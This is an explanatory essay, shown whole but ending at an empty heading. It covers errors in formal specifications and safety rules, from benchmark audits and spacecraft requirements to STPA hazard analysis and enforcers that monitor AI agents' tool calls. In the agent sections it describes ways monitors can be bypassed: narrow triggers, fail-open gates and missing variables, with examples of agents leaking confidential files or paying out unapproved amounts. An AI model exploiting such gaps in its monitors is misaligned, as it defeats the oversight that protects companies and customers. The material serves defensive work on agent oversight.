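Each verdict began with a language model, which is a reason for caution. But the other two agents, whose reports did not affect the verdicts, blamed the reference in 77 of the 81 tasks in the first and third rows. On the other 80 tasks they did so only eight times, usually where the text was ambiguous. The agreement of CLEVER's developers is stronger evidence, because they had no incentive to exaggerate their own mistakes. They reviewed only the errors that Sosso and colleagues had found, so the true number could be higher than 80.

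#### What was wrong with them

In 48 of the 80, the author had stumbled over the notation. The most common slip, in 15 references, was to write "and" where the rule needed "if … then". In a refund rule the difference would look like this:

- Intended: refund → amount ≤ 500 (if the call is a refund, its amount is at most 500).
- Written: refund ∧ amount ≤ 500 (the call is a refund and its amount is at most 500).

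An enforcer with the second version would block every call that was not a refund. In CLEVER, one reference specification required a divisor to be positive when it should have applied only to positive divisors. No program could satisfy it for a divisor of zero.

Missing brackets caused 12 more errors. Suppose the refund company requires that the customer has proved their identity (V) and that, if the amount is large (L), a manager has approved it (M). This rule is V ∧ (L → M). Without the brackets, Lean parses V ∧ L → M as (V ∧ L) → M, which is true whenever V is false, so an unidentified customer could receive any amount without approval. One of CLEVER's references lost its requirement about the area of a triangle this way. Other references were wrong because, in Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero.

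The remaining errors concerned meaning, though some of these references also had a small notation error. In 21 cases, the reference described the wrong task. One decrypted a message instead of encrypting it, another chose the smallest prime number instead of the largest, and a third used the midpoint between two values instead of the median. Others left out a necessary condition, added an unnecessary one or did not handle a special case, such as a list with one element.

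A second formulation should be best at catching notation errors, which affected more than half of the faulty references. One written by someone else might also catch a misread sentence. Automated testing catches some errors of both kinds, but Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier check of the same benchmark with automatically generated test inputs flagged only 18 tasks.

#### Why equivalence to a reference is not enough

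If a reference specification differs from what people meant, a proof that a new specification is equivalent to it shows that the new one is wrong too, and a correct specification can never pass. For 159 of the 161 tasks, the Claude agent wrote a specification that it rated a fair reading of the text, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference.

Ambiguous descriptions cause the same trouble even when the reference is reasonable. Two task descriptions did not specify whether the output should keep the order of the input. Another task was to find a root of a polynomial, a value at which it equals zero. The agents required an exact root, while the reference accepted an approximate one within a tolerance missing from the description. No program could have met the agents' stricter version, because the benchmark also required the answer to be a fraction, and x³ + 2 has no root that is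 a fraction.

Sosso and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking Claude for all the reasonable readings of 105 tasks. Claude produced 290 specifications, and 15 of them matched a reference. Guessing which reading the author had in mind did not work well, even with several attempts.

Two of the equivalences that Claude proved in CLEVER were vacuous. CLEVER required a proof that any given program satisfies one specification on all inputs if and only if it satisfies the other on all inputs. If no program can satisfy either specification, that statement is true regardless of what the specifications contain.

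In three other cases, a model had made the same mistake as the human author. For instance, one reference for finding the two closest numbers in a list omitted the case of two equal numbers, whose gap is zero. A specification from Kimi had the same omission. Three cases are too few to tell whether people and models tend to miss the same special cases or the models had been trained on the references in CLEVER, which had been public since February 2025.

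Trying to prove programs correct was not a reliable check either, since it exposed only about half of the faulty references, far fewer than comparing specifications did. The Claude agent wrote programs and proved them correct against 104 references, of which 34 were wrong. A program proved correct against a wrong reference may still be correct, because a reference that is too permissive also accepts correct programs, but the proof does not show whether the program matches its description.

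### From benchmark functions to safety constraints

CLEVER's fault rate of about half does not necessarily apply to safety rules in general. Many of its faults appear only for unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a divisor of zero, which may never occur in a particular system. Others come from peculiarities of Lean that a simpler policy language would not have. An engineer writing one rule for a braking system can also spend more time on it than someone writing 161 specifications can spend on each.

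In other respects the benchmarks are easier. Their tasks are short, most come with worked examples, and each has an agreed answer for at least the ordinary cases. They concern functions that take one input and return one output, whereas an enforcer has to judge a series of actions, often from incomplete information. Lahiri notes that most results so far concern self-contained functions, and asks what a specification of the output would mean for software that responds to events as they arrive.

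At Warsaw, the link between a signal and the world failed, and these benchmarks have no such link. When a program receives the list 3, 2, 3, the list is the input itself, not a signal that stands for something else. The Warsaw rule would have passed tests written in terms of the signals. To expose the error, someone would have had to propose a case about the aircraft itself, such as a landing on one leg, and ask whether the reversers should open.

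The kinds of mistake seem more likely than the error rate to carry over to enforcers' rules. Specialists also overlooked boundary cases in the Cassini requirements, and a missing bracket can remove a condition from an enforcer's rule just as it can from a benchmark's. The audit also shows that such mistakes can survive in specifications that other researchers build on.

All of these benchmarks judge a specification against a written description or agreed test answers, which stand in for what people meant. Sosso and colleagues could call a reference wrong when it contradicted the English text, but the refund company may not have a correct text to compare with. If its policy document reads "no refund above $500" because whoever drafted it never thought of repeated refunds, the engineer's rule matches the document exactly. Neither tests taken from the document nor an audit against it would reveal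 the error.

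## Hazard analysis and safety standards

Like the refund company, safety engineers often have no correct text to compare a rule with. Instead, they start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to the rules that would prevent it. This is called hazard analysis. Much of the case for applying it to software requirements comes from spacecraft, whose builders keep detailed records of what goes wrong.

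### Errors found in testing

In 1993 Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory analysed 387 software errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo probes. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake caused it, and what in the development process had made that mistake likely. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, a post by the software blogger acolyer, summarises the study.

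She sorted the faults in the programs into four main classes:

- **Behavioural faults:** the software performs a required function incorrectly. These made up 52% of the safety-related faults on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
- **Operating faults:** the software omits a required operation, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- **Conditional faults:** a condition or limit has the wrong value, such as $5,000 in place of $500. Of all the conditional faults, 73% were safety-related.
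- **Interface faults:** the software interacts incorrectly with another part of the system.

Interface faults came mostly from poor communication between teams, typically software developers and systems engineers. The other three classes came mainly from a failure to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind, a requirement was missing. Safety-related errors tended to originate earlier than other errors, which more often began in the design phase.

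Lutz recommended that developers study the interfaces between the software and the system, identify hazards during requirements analysis, and add formal specifications to the prose. Her Cassini trial with Ampo, described earlier, followed the last recommendation.

### Requirements discovered in flight

Lutz and her JPL colleague Inés Carmen Mikulski also examined reports from spacecraft in flight, because the errors caught in testing do not show which errors testing misses. Operators write these reports whenever a spacecraft does something they did not expect, even if the software is working correctly.

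Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, compared 463 reports from testing the twin Mars Exploration Rovers with the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft already launched, looking for cases in which people had learned something new about the requirements.

| What people discovered | How they resolved it | Testing (463 reports) | Flight (189 critical reports) |
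|---|---|---|---|
| A missing requirement | Changed the software | 46 | 11 |
| A missing requirement or an unexpected interaction | Changed an operating procedure | 3 | 7 |
| They had misunderstood a correct requirement | Improved the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| They had misunderstood a correct requirement | Changed nothing | 26 | 4 |

That is 80 reports from testing (17%) and 25 from flight (13%). Lutz and Mikulski's *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations* describes several misunderstandings, including one in which the command "deploy" closed an instrument's cover and "stow" opened it. The software did what its specification required, but an operator could easily have told it to do the opposite of what she meant.

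Of the 11 requirements found to be missing in flight, seven concerned rare events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily blinded a spacecraft to its position. The other four made the software compensate for hardware that had failed or turned out to have limitations. In *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, Lutz and Mikulski were surprised that changes to requirements after launch rarely corrected wrong ones. They suggest that testing had removed most of the wrong requirements, leaving requirements that nobody had written. They found it hard to see how a better process on the ground could have anticipated these missing requirements.

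Not every serious problem in flight came from the requirements, however. Engineers changed the flight software in response to 44 of the 189 critical reports. Eleven of those changes implemented the new requirements, while 15 corrected only code and nine corrected the design. (The remaining nine were unclassified or fell into minor categories.)

### Leveson's claim about accidents

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, writes in *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* that software-related accidents are "almost never" due to unreliable software or to software that fails to satisfy its specification. In her view, the software usually does exactly what its specification requires, and the specification is wrong. If she is right, verifying software against its specification does little to prevent accidents, and even a perfect proof that an enforcer meets its specification would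 give limited protection.

Leveson cites two works for this, her own 1995 textbook and an early version of Lutz's study. Lutz's data support only part of the claim. They cover errors that were caught in testing and caused no accidents. In the largest class, behavioural faults, the software did not meet its functional requirements. Lutz traced many of these faults to a misunderstanding of the requirements, which supports Leveson's view that requirements matter most. But verification can catch such a fault when the requirement itself is correct, because the program then violates the requirement that the programmer misread.

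In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, Leveson also compared five accidents between 1996 and 1999. They involved the rocket Ariane 5, two Mars probes, a military satellite, and the solar observatory SOHO, which lost contact with its controllers for four months. She found similar weaknesses behind all five, including overconfidence, unclear responsibility and poor specifications.

She had come across these cases while evaluating accident models, and selected accidents that involved software in some way. This is a reasonable way to learn how such accidents happen, but it cannot show how often each cause occurs. She also did not compare the five projects with successful ones, which may have had overconfident managers and poor specifications too. In several of the official reports, investigators blamed the software without examining how the error had got into it, so she had to look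 for that information elsewhere.

An accident counts against her claim if the written requirement was adequate and the software violated it. Two of her five cases seem to qualify. In one, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because a ground program supplied thruster data in English units when the interface specification called for metric. In the other, a satellite ended up in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in a data file. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander supports her claim. The sensors in its legs were known to give a false touchdown signal as the legs unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software probably treated that signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres up.

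Her definition of a requirements flaw also makes the claim hard to refute. It covers unsafe behaviour that the requirements specify, missing requirements, and unsafe behaviour *beyond* what the requirements specify. An ordinary programming mistake that makes software do something extra could fall under the third category.

#### What other data show

The most useful independent data come from *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, by Lorraine Prokop, a software specialist at NASA. Her team collected 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace, in which software behaved unexpectedly. They included every case they could find with credible documentation, whatever the cause. They judged that additional code would have averted 22 of the 55 (40%), and that ten (18%) were programming errors in the traditional sense. One incident was in both groups,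 so 24 were in neither. Many of these 24 involved wrong data or a bad command, and could support Leveson or count against her depending on what the requirements were.

Even the two clear categories need interpretation. Prokop notes that one could equate missing code with missing requirements, but thinks requirements are rarely detailed enough for that in practice. Her example is the F-22 fighters whose computers crashed in 2007 as they crossed the International Date Line. She doubts that anyone should have written a requirement about the date line, and asks whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the error.

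People who study the same accident can also classify it differently. The first Ariane 5 exploded after its guidance software failed to convert a number that was too large for the format. Prokop lists this as a programming error, while Leveson attributes it to errors of specification and design. The software came from Ariane 4, so one can blame either the unprotected conversion or the people who reused the software without checking it against the new rocket's flight.

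*Out of Control*, a study of 34 control-system incidents by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, found that inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them. The tutorial slides *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* cite this figure to support the claim that poor requirements cause "most" accidents, although 44% is less than half. They also cite a sentence from a document about SpecTRM, but this is not independent evidence because Leveson and her students developed SpecTRM, a requirements toolset.

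NASA (2013) reports a review of software problems in which most of 130 root causes were an inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not coding errors. This supports Leveson, though it combines requirements with design. By contrast, Quartz quotes NASA's finding that "breakdowns in the design and code phase" introduced the defects in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which failed to reach the space station on its first test flight.

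The evidence supports the claim that requirements errors cause a large share of serious software problems, but not Leveson's stronger claim that they cause almost all of them. Her claim may be closer to the truth where developers verify their software most strictly. If testing and review remove nearly all coding errors, most of the remaining errors will be in the requirements, even if coding errors were originally more common. Verification would still be important in that case, because the pattern would last only as long as developers kept verifying.

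### How STPA works

Hazard analysis is older than most safety-critical software. It grew out of the American missile programmes of the 1950s, which had too many accidents despite a strong emphasis on safety. Leveson remarks that military aircraft accidents were usually blamed on the pilot, which was impossible with missiles because they had no pilots.

Two common techniques are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault tree analysis. In FMEA, analysts consider how each component could fail and trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. Leveson argues that both were developed for hardware that wears out at random and are not very effective against design errors. An FMEA of the refund system would cover a crashed enforcer or an unavailable database, but it could easily miss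 the two refunds of $300, because no component fails when the company pays them.

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents of this kind, and she and John Thomas describe it in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts using STPA treat safety as a control problem and look for actions that would be dangerous even if every component worked. For the refund rule, the analysis goes as follows.

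**Losses.** The analyst first asks the people responsible which outcomes they cannot accept. The refund manager names two losses: the company makes a payment she would have refused, and a customer does not receive money they are owed.

A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. The manager's hazard for the first loss is that a customer has received more than $500 in a day without approval. For the second loss, it is that a customer's approved refund remains unpaid. This step adds the daily total to the analysis, because the first hazard depends on everything the customer has received that day, while the written rule covers only the contents of a single call.

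**Control structure.** The analyst then draws a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The manager gives approvals, the agent requests refunds, the enforcer releases or blocks each request, and the payment system pays the customer. The diagram shows that the enforcer receives no record of earlier payments, so it cannot calculate the day's total, and that the manager's telephone call doesn't reach it either.

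**Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analyst considers four ways in which it could cause a hazard.

| Way of being unsafe | Example for the action "release a refund" |
|---|---|
| Someone or something fails to provide it | The enforcer blocks a $600 refund that the manager has approved |
| It is provided in the wrong circumstances | The enforcer releases $300 to a customer who has already received $300 that day without approval |
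| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The enforcer releases $600 before the manager has decided |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | A series of instalments continues after the company has paid what it owed |

The second row contains the error in the written rule. A $300 refund is harmless in the morning but hazardous in the afternoon, so the analyst has to check what else has happened that day.

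Next, the analyst identifies causal scenarios, which are the ways each unsafe action could come about. The enforcer might release the second $300 because it checks only the current call. Adding a running total would fix that, but the same hazard could still occur if the agent sends two calls at the same moment, because the enforcer may check both before the payment system records either. Both checks then use a total of $0, each refund is within the limit, and the customer receives $600.

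**Constraints.** Finally, the analyst turns the unsafe actions and scenarios into requirements. If a₁ to aₖ are the day's refunds to one customer, including the one now requested, and e is any extra amount a manager has approved, the enforcer may release the latest refund only when

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ ≤ 500 + e.

Two refunds of $300 without approval total $600, which exceeds the $500 limit, so the enforcer blocks the second. If the manager approves a single refund of $600, e is 100 and the enforcer releases the refund. The diagram and the scenarios also imply two more constraints. The manager must record approvals where the enforcer can read them, and the enforcer must reserve each amount before it checks the next call.

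STPA can also distinguish the two companies that none of the checks on the written rule could tell apart. The company that wanted to avoid its bank's fee on transfers above $500 would name that fee as its loss. Its hazard would be a single large transfer, and the analysis would lead back to the original rule. The results differ between the companies because each analysis starts from the losses that the company's own people name.

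The way the hazard is described limits what the method can find. If the manager had described it as "a refund above $500", the analyst would have had no obvious reason to add up the day's payments. A fault tree could also have found the problem if its author had started from a customer being paid too much. In this example, much of the benefit comes from describing the harm before looking at the rule.

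#### Checklists and comparisons

A checklist takes less work. *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, which Lutz rewrote in plain English, lists questions that apply to almost any control system. The questions include whether the specification covers the software's response to every out-of-range value, and what the software does if an expected input never arrives. For refunds, these questions would reveal that the rule allows a refund of minus $100 and does not define what happens when the approval database does not respond. They would be less likely to reveal the problem with the daily total, because $300 is in range and arrives when expected.

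Few researchers have compared hazard-analysis methods under controlled conditions. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to three systems: a train door, an anti-lock brake and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use. STPA was significantly more effective at identifying software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts more time.

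The result is only modest evidence for STPA, because students may benefit more than experts from a method that prompts them with four kinds of unsafe action, and a longer list of requirements does not necessarily prevent more accidents. In a later case study of a car's collision-avoidance system, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods*, Sulaman and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar results.

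### What aviation standards require

Safety standards require developers to produce evidence that they have addressed these concerns. In civil aviation, SAE International's ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and DO-178C, published by the standards body RTCA in 2011, covers the software inside them.

ARP4754 defines validation as determining that the requirements are correct and complete. Developers assess how bad the failure of each function could be and assign the function a level from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how much validation evidence they need. They can validate a requirement by tracing it to its source, by analysis, modelling or testing, by comparison with a similar system already in service, or by engineering review. They also have to justify the assumptions behind the requirements. At the two highest levels, someone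 other than the requirement's author has to take part in validating it.

For each requirement, developers record its source, how they validated it and what they concluded. An auditor can tell from this record whether anyone checked the rule that a thrust reverser needs 6.3 tonnes on each landing gear leg, but not whether the reviewer considered a banked landing in a crosswind. Completeness is harder to audit, because the record has no entry for a requirement that nobody wrote. ARP4754 gives developers good ways to look for omissions, but experts must judge when developers have looked hard enough.

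Once the system's requirements are settled, developers pass some of them to the software team, and DO-178C applies. It mainly covers verification. Reviewers check that the software's requirements comply with the system's, that the design complies with the software's requirements, and that the code complies with the design. Testers derive tests from the requirements, including tests with abnormal inputs, and measure which parts of the code those tests exercise. For level A software, they have to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

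This measurement can expose some faults in the requirements. If the tests never reach a piece of code, the team has to find out why, and one possible reason is that the requirement for that code is missing. But the measurement can't expose a missing requirement if the code for it is missing too. The tests at $500 and $501 that gave the refund rule full mutation coverage would also satisfy this measurement, because the running total is in neither the requirements nor the code.

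Prokop raises this problem when discussing her 40% figure, asking how testing existing code can reveal missing code. She recommends reserving part of the testing for abnormal situations and random inputs, and testing with real hardware under realistic conditions. Under DO-178C, software developers who add a requirement that does not come from the system's requirements must report it to the people assessing the system's safety. If an engineer decided on her own that the refund limit applied to each call, this report would give the manager a chance to object.

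### IEC 61508 and failures that are not random

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures occur at unpredictable times as parts degrade. A systematic failure has a definite cause, recurs whenever the same conditions do, and stops only when someone changes the design, procedures or documentation. The standard lists mistakes in the safety requirements among the causes of systematic failure, so the error in the $500 rule is systematic.

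A spare is the usual remedy for random failures, but it doesn't correct a wrong rule. If one enforcer crashes occasionally, a second can take over, but two enforcers with the same rule will both allow two refunds of $300. On Ariane 5, the main and backup guidance computers both received the same unexpected value and shut down, as designed. Using different programs helps less than expected if they share a specification. Prokop cites an experiment in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would have by chance, and recommends that backup software start from different requirements.

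Under IEC 61508, developers calculate a failure rate for the hardware. For systematic failures, they follow prescribed procedures and choose techniques from tables that recommend stricter methods at higher safety levels. Formal methods for specifying software requirements, for example, are "highly recommended" only at the highest of the four levels. Developers must also derive the safety requirements from a hazard and risk analysis and have the work independently assessed.

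The evidence therefore consists largely of records that competent people used suitable methods. Requiring such records is sensible when nobody can count the remaining errors, but the tables of recommended techniques do not show how many errors each technique removes. Two teams could use the same techniques and produce specifications of very different quality.

### ISO 21448 and automated driving

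ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, including hazards caused by specification error. It deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, while a companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electronic systems. A hazard under ISO 21448 can come from a performance insufficiency, such as a camera that cannot see a pedestrian against a low sun, or from an insufficiency of specification, when the specified behaviour is incomplete or unsuitable for some situation. A "triggering condition" is whatever in the environment turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour.

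Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco could be an example of both faulty perception and a faulty rule. ISO 21448 requires engineers to reduce the risk from both, so they can act without first deciding which was the real fault.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers analyse the known hazardous scenarios and change the function, restrict where the car may operate, or improve its sensors. They search for unknown ones using methods such as long road tests, simulations with varied conditions, and monitoring after release. They can then deal with the scenarios they find in the same way as the known ones.

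Developers must state in advance what level of risk they will accept and how much testing would support the claim that they have reached it. They must then argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. They still have to use judgement to choose the acceptance criterion and to decide whether their tests resemble the roads where the car will drive. A company could test its cars for a long time without another car ever throwing a pedestrian into their path, and so learn nothing about its rule for that situation.

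### Can a list of hazards be complete?

Supporters of STPA can reply that it doesn't rely only on imagination, because its four questions cover almost every way an action can be wrong. The action may not be provided, or it may be provided but be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. This is an advantage over an open-ended discussion, but the analysis is complete only for the actions in the diagram, the circumstances the analyst considers, and the losses people name.

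If the analyst draws "the customer" as one box and assumes that each customer has one account, she can answer all four questions correctly for every action and still miss the person with two accounts who receives $500 through each. The finished analysis would look the same if each customer really did have only one account.

Prokop estimated that nobody could reasonably have foreseen nine of the 55 incidents (16%), a judgement she calls highly subjective. The nine include the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, although investigators criticised Boeing for letting the system act on a single sensor, a weakness that a careful hazard analysis could have identified. If some of the nine were foreseeable, her estimate understates how many accidents better analysis could have prevented. But her team made that judgement knowing how each incident had ended, whereas a developer has to decide whether a list of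 hazards is long enough before anything has gone wrong.

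## Enforced policies for AI agents

Companies that deploy AI agents often start with a document they already have, such as a refund policy or a staff handbook, and turn its sentences into rules for an enforcer. Hazard analysis, by contrast, starts with a harm. Language models now do part of the work of turning sentences into rules. The meaning of a sentence can change several times before it becomes an enforced rule.

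### From a sentence to a blocked call

Suppose the refund company's policy document says, "A manager must approve before any customer receives more than $500 in refunds in a day." *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger names an event, such as an attempted bank transfer. The check lists yes-or-no tests, and the rule takes effect only if all of them are true. The enforcement then stops the action, asks the user to confirm it, has the language model re-examine it, or takes some other action.

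In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to her son Bob. The policy is to ask for confirmation unless the recipient is a verified family member:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The refund policy could take the same form:

```
rule @refund_limit
trigger RefundCustomer
check total_today_above_500
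      !has_manager_approval
enforce stop
end
```

This improves on the company's old rule by covering both the running total and approvals. But somebody still had to find the rule in the document, choose the facts it refers to and write the tests. The enforcer also has to recognise what the agent is doing and respond.

Errors can start with the search for relevant passages in the policy document. Suppose one sentence limits refunds, and a definition three pages earlier counts store credit as a refund. A person or model that copies only the sentence about the limit will write a rule that covers only cash payments, and the agent can then give away any amount of store credit.

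The next task is to choose variables, the facts that the rule will use. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, AWS's guide to a service that compares an AI system's answers with a company's policy, includes a sample rule that makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave if they have worked for more than 12 months. The logic expresses this as `tenureMonths` being greater than 12. Elsewhere, the guide recommends describing `tenureMonths` as the number of *complete* months worked. A full-time employee who has worked for 12 months and three weeks has completed only 12 months, so the rule does not establish that she is eligible, even though she has worked for more than 12. The rule and the description are each sensible, but using them together causes the error.

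A fact cannot affect the verdict if the policy has no variable for it. AWS warns that if a policy has no variable for whether a doctor's note is genuine, its service might accept a student's claim that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake note.

In AgentSpec, much of a rule's meaning lies in the code behind each test. The name `is_to_family_member` omits the word "verified". The code might look up the recipient in a list of checked contacts or merely compare surnames, and the rule would look the same either way. Similarly, `total_today_above_500` does not specify when the day starts or whether the total includes refunds the bank is still processing. The trigger can also be too narrow. If the agent has a separate tool for goodwill payments, using that tool does not trigger the refund rule.

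The enforcer must then recognise what the agent is doing. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor whose rules required approval before risky actions such as payments. The recordings from AgentDojo, a security benchmark, contained no approval events, so every payment looked unapproved. The rules fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%), including 79.2% of the harmless banking runs. The monitor also treated "ack" as a sign of approval, and at first it matched those letters in the names of unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. The formulas were reasonable, and the errors came from missing or wrong inputs.

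Even a complete record of an agent's commands may not show which ones should be blocked. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and uploads the file again with exactly the same command. An enforcer should allow the first upload and block the second. The paper's enforcer, also called Tether, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records what the command reads, writes and sends, and tracks where confidential data have gone. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether errs on the side of caution and treats the second file as containing data from the first.

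Finally, engineers have to choose what the enforcer does when a rule applies. The refund rule uses `stop`. If an engineer instead copied `user_inspection` from the transfer rule, the enforcer would ask the user to confirm the refund, and in a customer-service chat that user may be the customer who wants it. Engineers also have to decide what happens if the enforcer crashes. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a gate (a small program that checks a call before it runs) lets the call through if the gate hits an error, so that faulty gates don't block legitimate work. That choice affects what the agent can do, but a policy document is unlikely to mention it.

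### How accurate is the translation?

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. It reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. PDDL is a language for describing a starting situation, a goal and the available actions to planning software. Dantas and colleagues add that such translations are usually well formed, so a tool that checks only their grammar would accept many wrong ones.

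This figure comes from a single benchmark of planning problems, and the accuracy for policy rules could be higher or lower. It could be higher because a refund rule has only a few parts, while a PDDL description can go wrong in any of its objects, relations or goals. It could be lower because policy documents often leave things out, while a benchmark's descriptions have to be fairly complete for there to be an agreed right answer.

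Dantas and colleagues rated their evidence with GRADE, a scale developed in medicine, and gave seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating, "very low", which means they expect further studies to produce substantially different figures. Each of those claims rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. They still consider specification the field's bottleneck. The benchmark results described earlier, in which both models and human experts wrote many faulty specifications, support that view better than any single percentage does.

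Two other results are closer to enforcement. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model since superseded, write AgentSpec rules for agents that control robots. The rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, so about 4% of their interventions were unnecessary and they missed about 29% of the hazards. Judged by the benchmark's labels, the rules were too permissive much more often than too strict, like the Python specifications that GPT-5 wrote. For self-driving cars, o1's rules prevented law-breaking in five of eight scenarios.

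*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) translates the written instructions in agent "skills" (packages of instructions, scripts and tools) into rules. On 152 labelled runs, the system found 95.8% of the violations, and about one in ten of its alarms was false. These scores cover the whole process from written instruction to verdict, so either a wrong rule or a misread action lowers them.

The instructions themselves can also be defective. Li and colleagues confirmed rule violations in 34 of 216 runs that used published skills. They also found a specification defect in how some of NVIDIA's skills work together, which the maintainer acknowledged.

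### Assessing a policy before it runs

Developers can look for such errors before they rely on a policy. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks tool scores a policy against the document it came from. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) compared their rules with the source document by hand, clause by clause. Sistla and colleagues proved that certain consequences follow from Tether's policy. Each result depends on the standard the developers used.

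| Result | What the developers compare | What they compare it with | An error that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's coverage and accuracy scores | The extracted rules | The source document | The document does not express what the company meant |
| Amazon's confidence score | One model's translation of an answer | Other models' translations | All the models misread the answer in the same way |
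| Soteria's coverage check | The list of formulas | The clauses of the policy | A clause has a formula, but the formula is wrong |
| Soteria's conformance rate | The agent's tool calls | The formulas | Any mistake in the formulas |
| Tether's proofs | The enforced policy | Seven statements by the same researchers | A harm that none of the seven covers, or a rule that is too strict |

#### Amazon's scores

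According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a company uploads a document, and language models extract variables and logical rules from it. The service then produces a "fidelity report" with two scores between 0 and 1, coverage for how much of the document the policy represents and accuracy for how faithfully the rules represent it. The report also breaks the document into single statements, links each rule to the statements that support it, and explains the connection. A manager who cannot read formal logic can therefore see which sentence a rule came from and object to the rule.

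AWS says a high accuracy score indicates a closer match to the document's intent, but the service has only the document's text. If the document states the limit wrongly, a rule that copies the mistake could receive a perfect score, and its links would correctly point to the sentence containing the mistake.

The service also generates test scenarios so people can judge whether the rules are right. Users can also write their own test questions and answers and compare the expected results with the actual ones. A scenario with two $300 refunds would expose the fault in the per-call rule if a manager saw it. But if the generated scenarios use only the policy's variables, and the policy has no variable for the day's total, none of them can describe that case.

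Once the policy is in use, the service has several language models translate each answer into logic, and a solver then checks the translation against the rules. AWS calls the solver's step mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing. As with the vote among 30 specifications described earlier, the models can agree on a wrong translation.

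The checks report their findings but do not block anything, so the company's own software has to act on them. These descriptions of the scores come from AWS, which does not provide an independent test of how well a high score predicts a correct policy.

#### Soteria's clause-by-clause check

Soteria has the agent write a plan before it acts. A verifier checks the plan against the policy, and a monitor then checks each tool call. To prepare the policy, He and colleagues had a language model draft formulas from the document, then inspected the drafts and wrote any missing formulas. They checked that each rule in the document had at least one formula if it concerned a change to data and the monitor could enforce it from the tool calls. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas.

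The formulas can be wrong even when every clause has one. One of the formulas allows an airline agent to cancel a reservation only after a check has confirmed that the passenger has not flown any of its flights. It sets no limit on the time between the check and the cancellation, so an agent could confirm this in the morning and cancel in the evening, even if the flight had left at noon. This may never happen in the benchmark, where conversations are short, but it could in a system that keeps requests open for days.

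He and colleagues report that they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing their results. Looking at what agents did exposed errors that careful reading had not, which is a good reason to do both.

Across 207 tasks and four language models, no run with Soteria violated a formula, which He et al. describe as 100% conformance. This shows that the monitor works, but any monitor that blocks every violation of its formulas should score 100% when judged by those same formulas. AgentSpec, which they tested for comparison with its own kind of rules, conformed to Soteria's formulas in 46.5% to 93.0% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. Part of that gap exists because AgentSpec's rules cannot express some of the requirements. The same AgentSpec runs could have scored much higher if they had been measured against AgentSpec's own rules.

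Task completion is more independent evidence, because the benchmarks define the right outcome separately. With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks. In the tasks it completed, at least, the formulas did not rule out the right outcome.

On the third benchmark, Toolathlon, the same model without any guardrail reached the right outcome in 30.2% of tasks, but it did so without breaking a formula in only 11.6%. This result is harder to interpret because we can't tell from the scores alone whether the agent was careless or the formulas were too strict. For example, one formula requires the agent to read back every file it writes. An agent that writes a correct file but skips this step has broken φ, although the user may not mind.

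#### Tether's proofs

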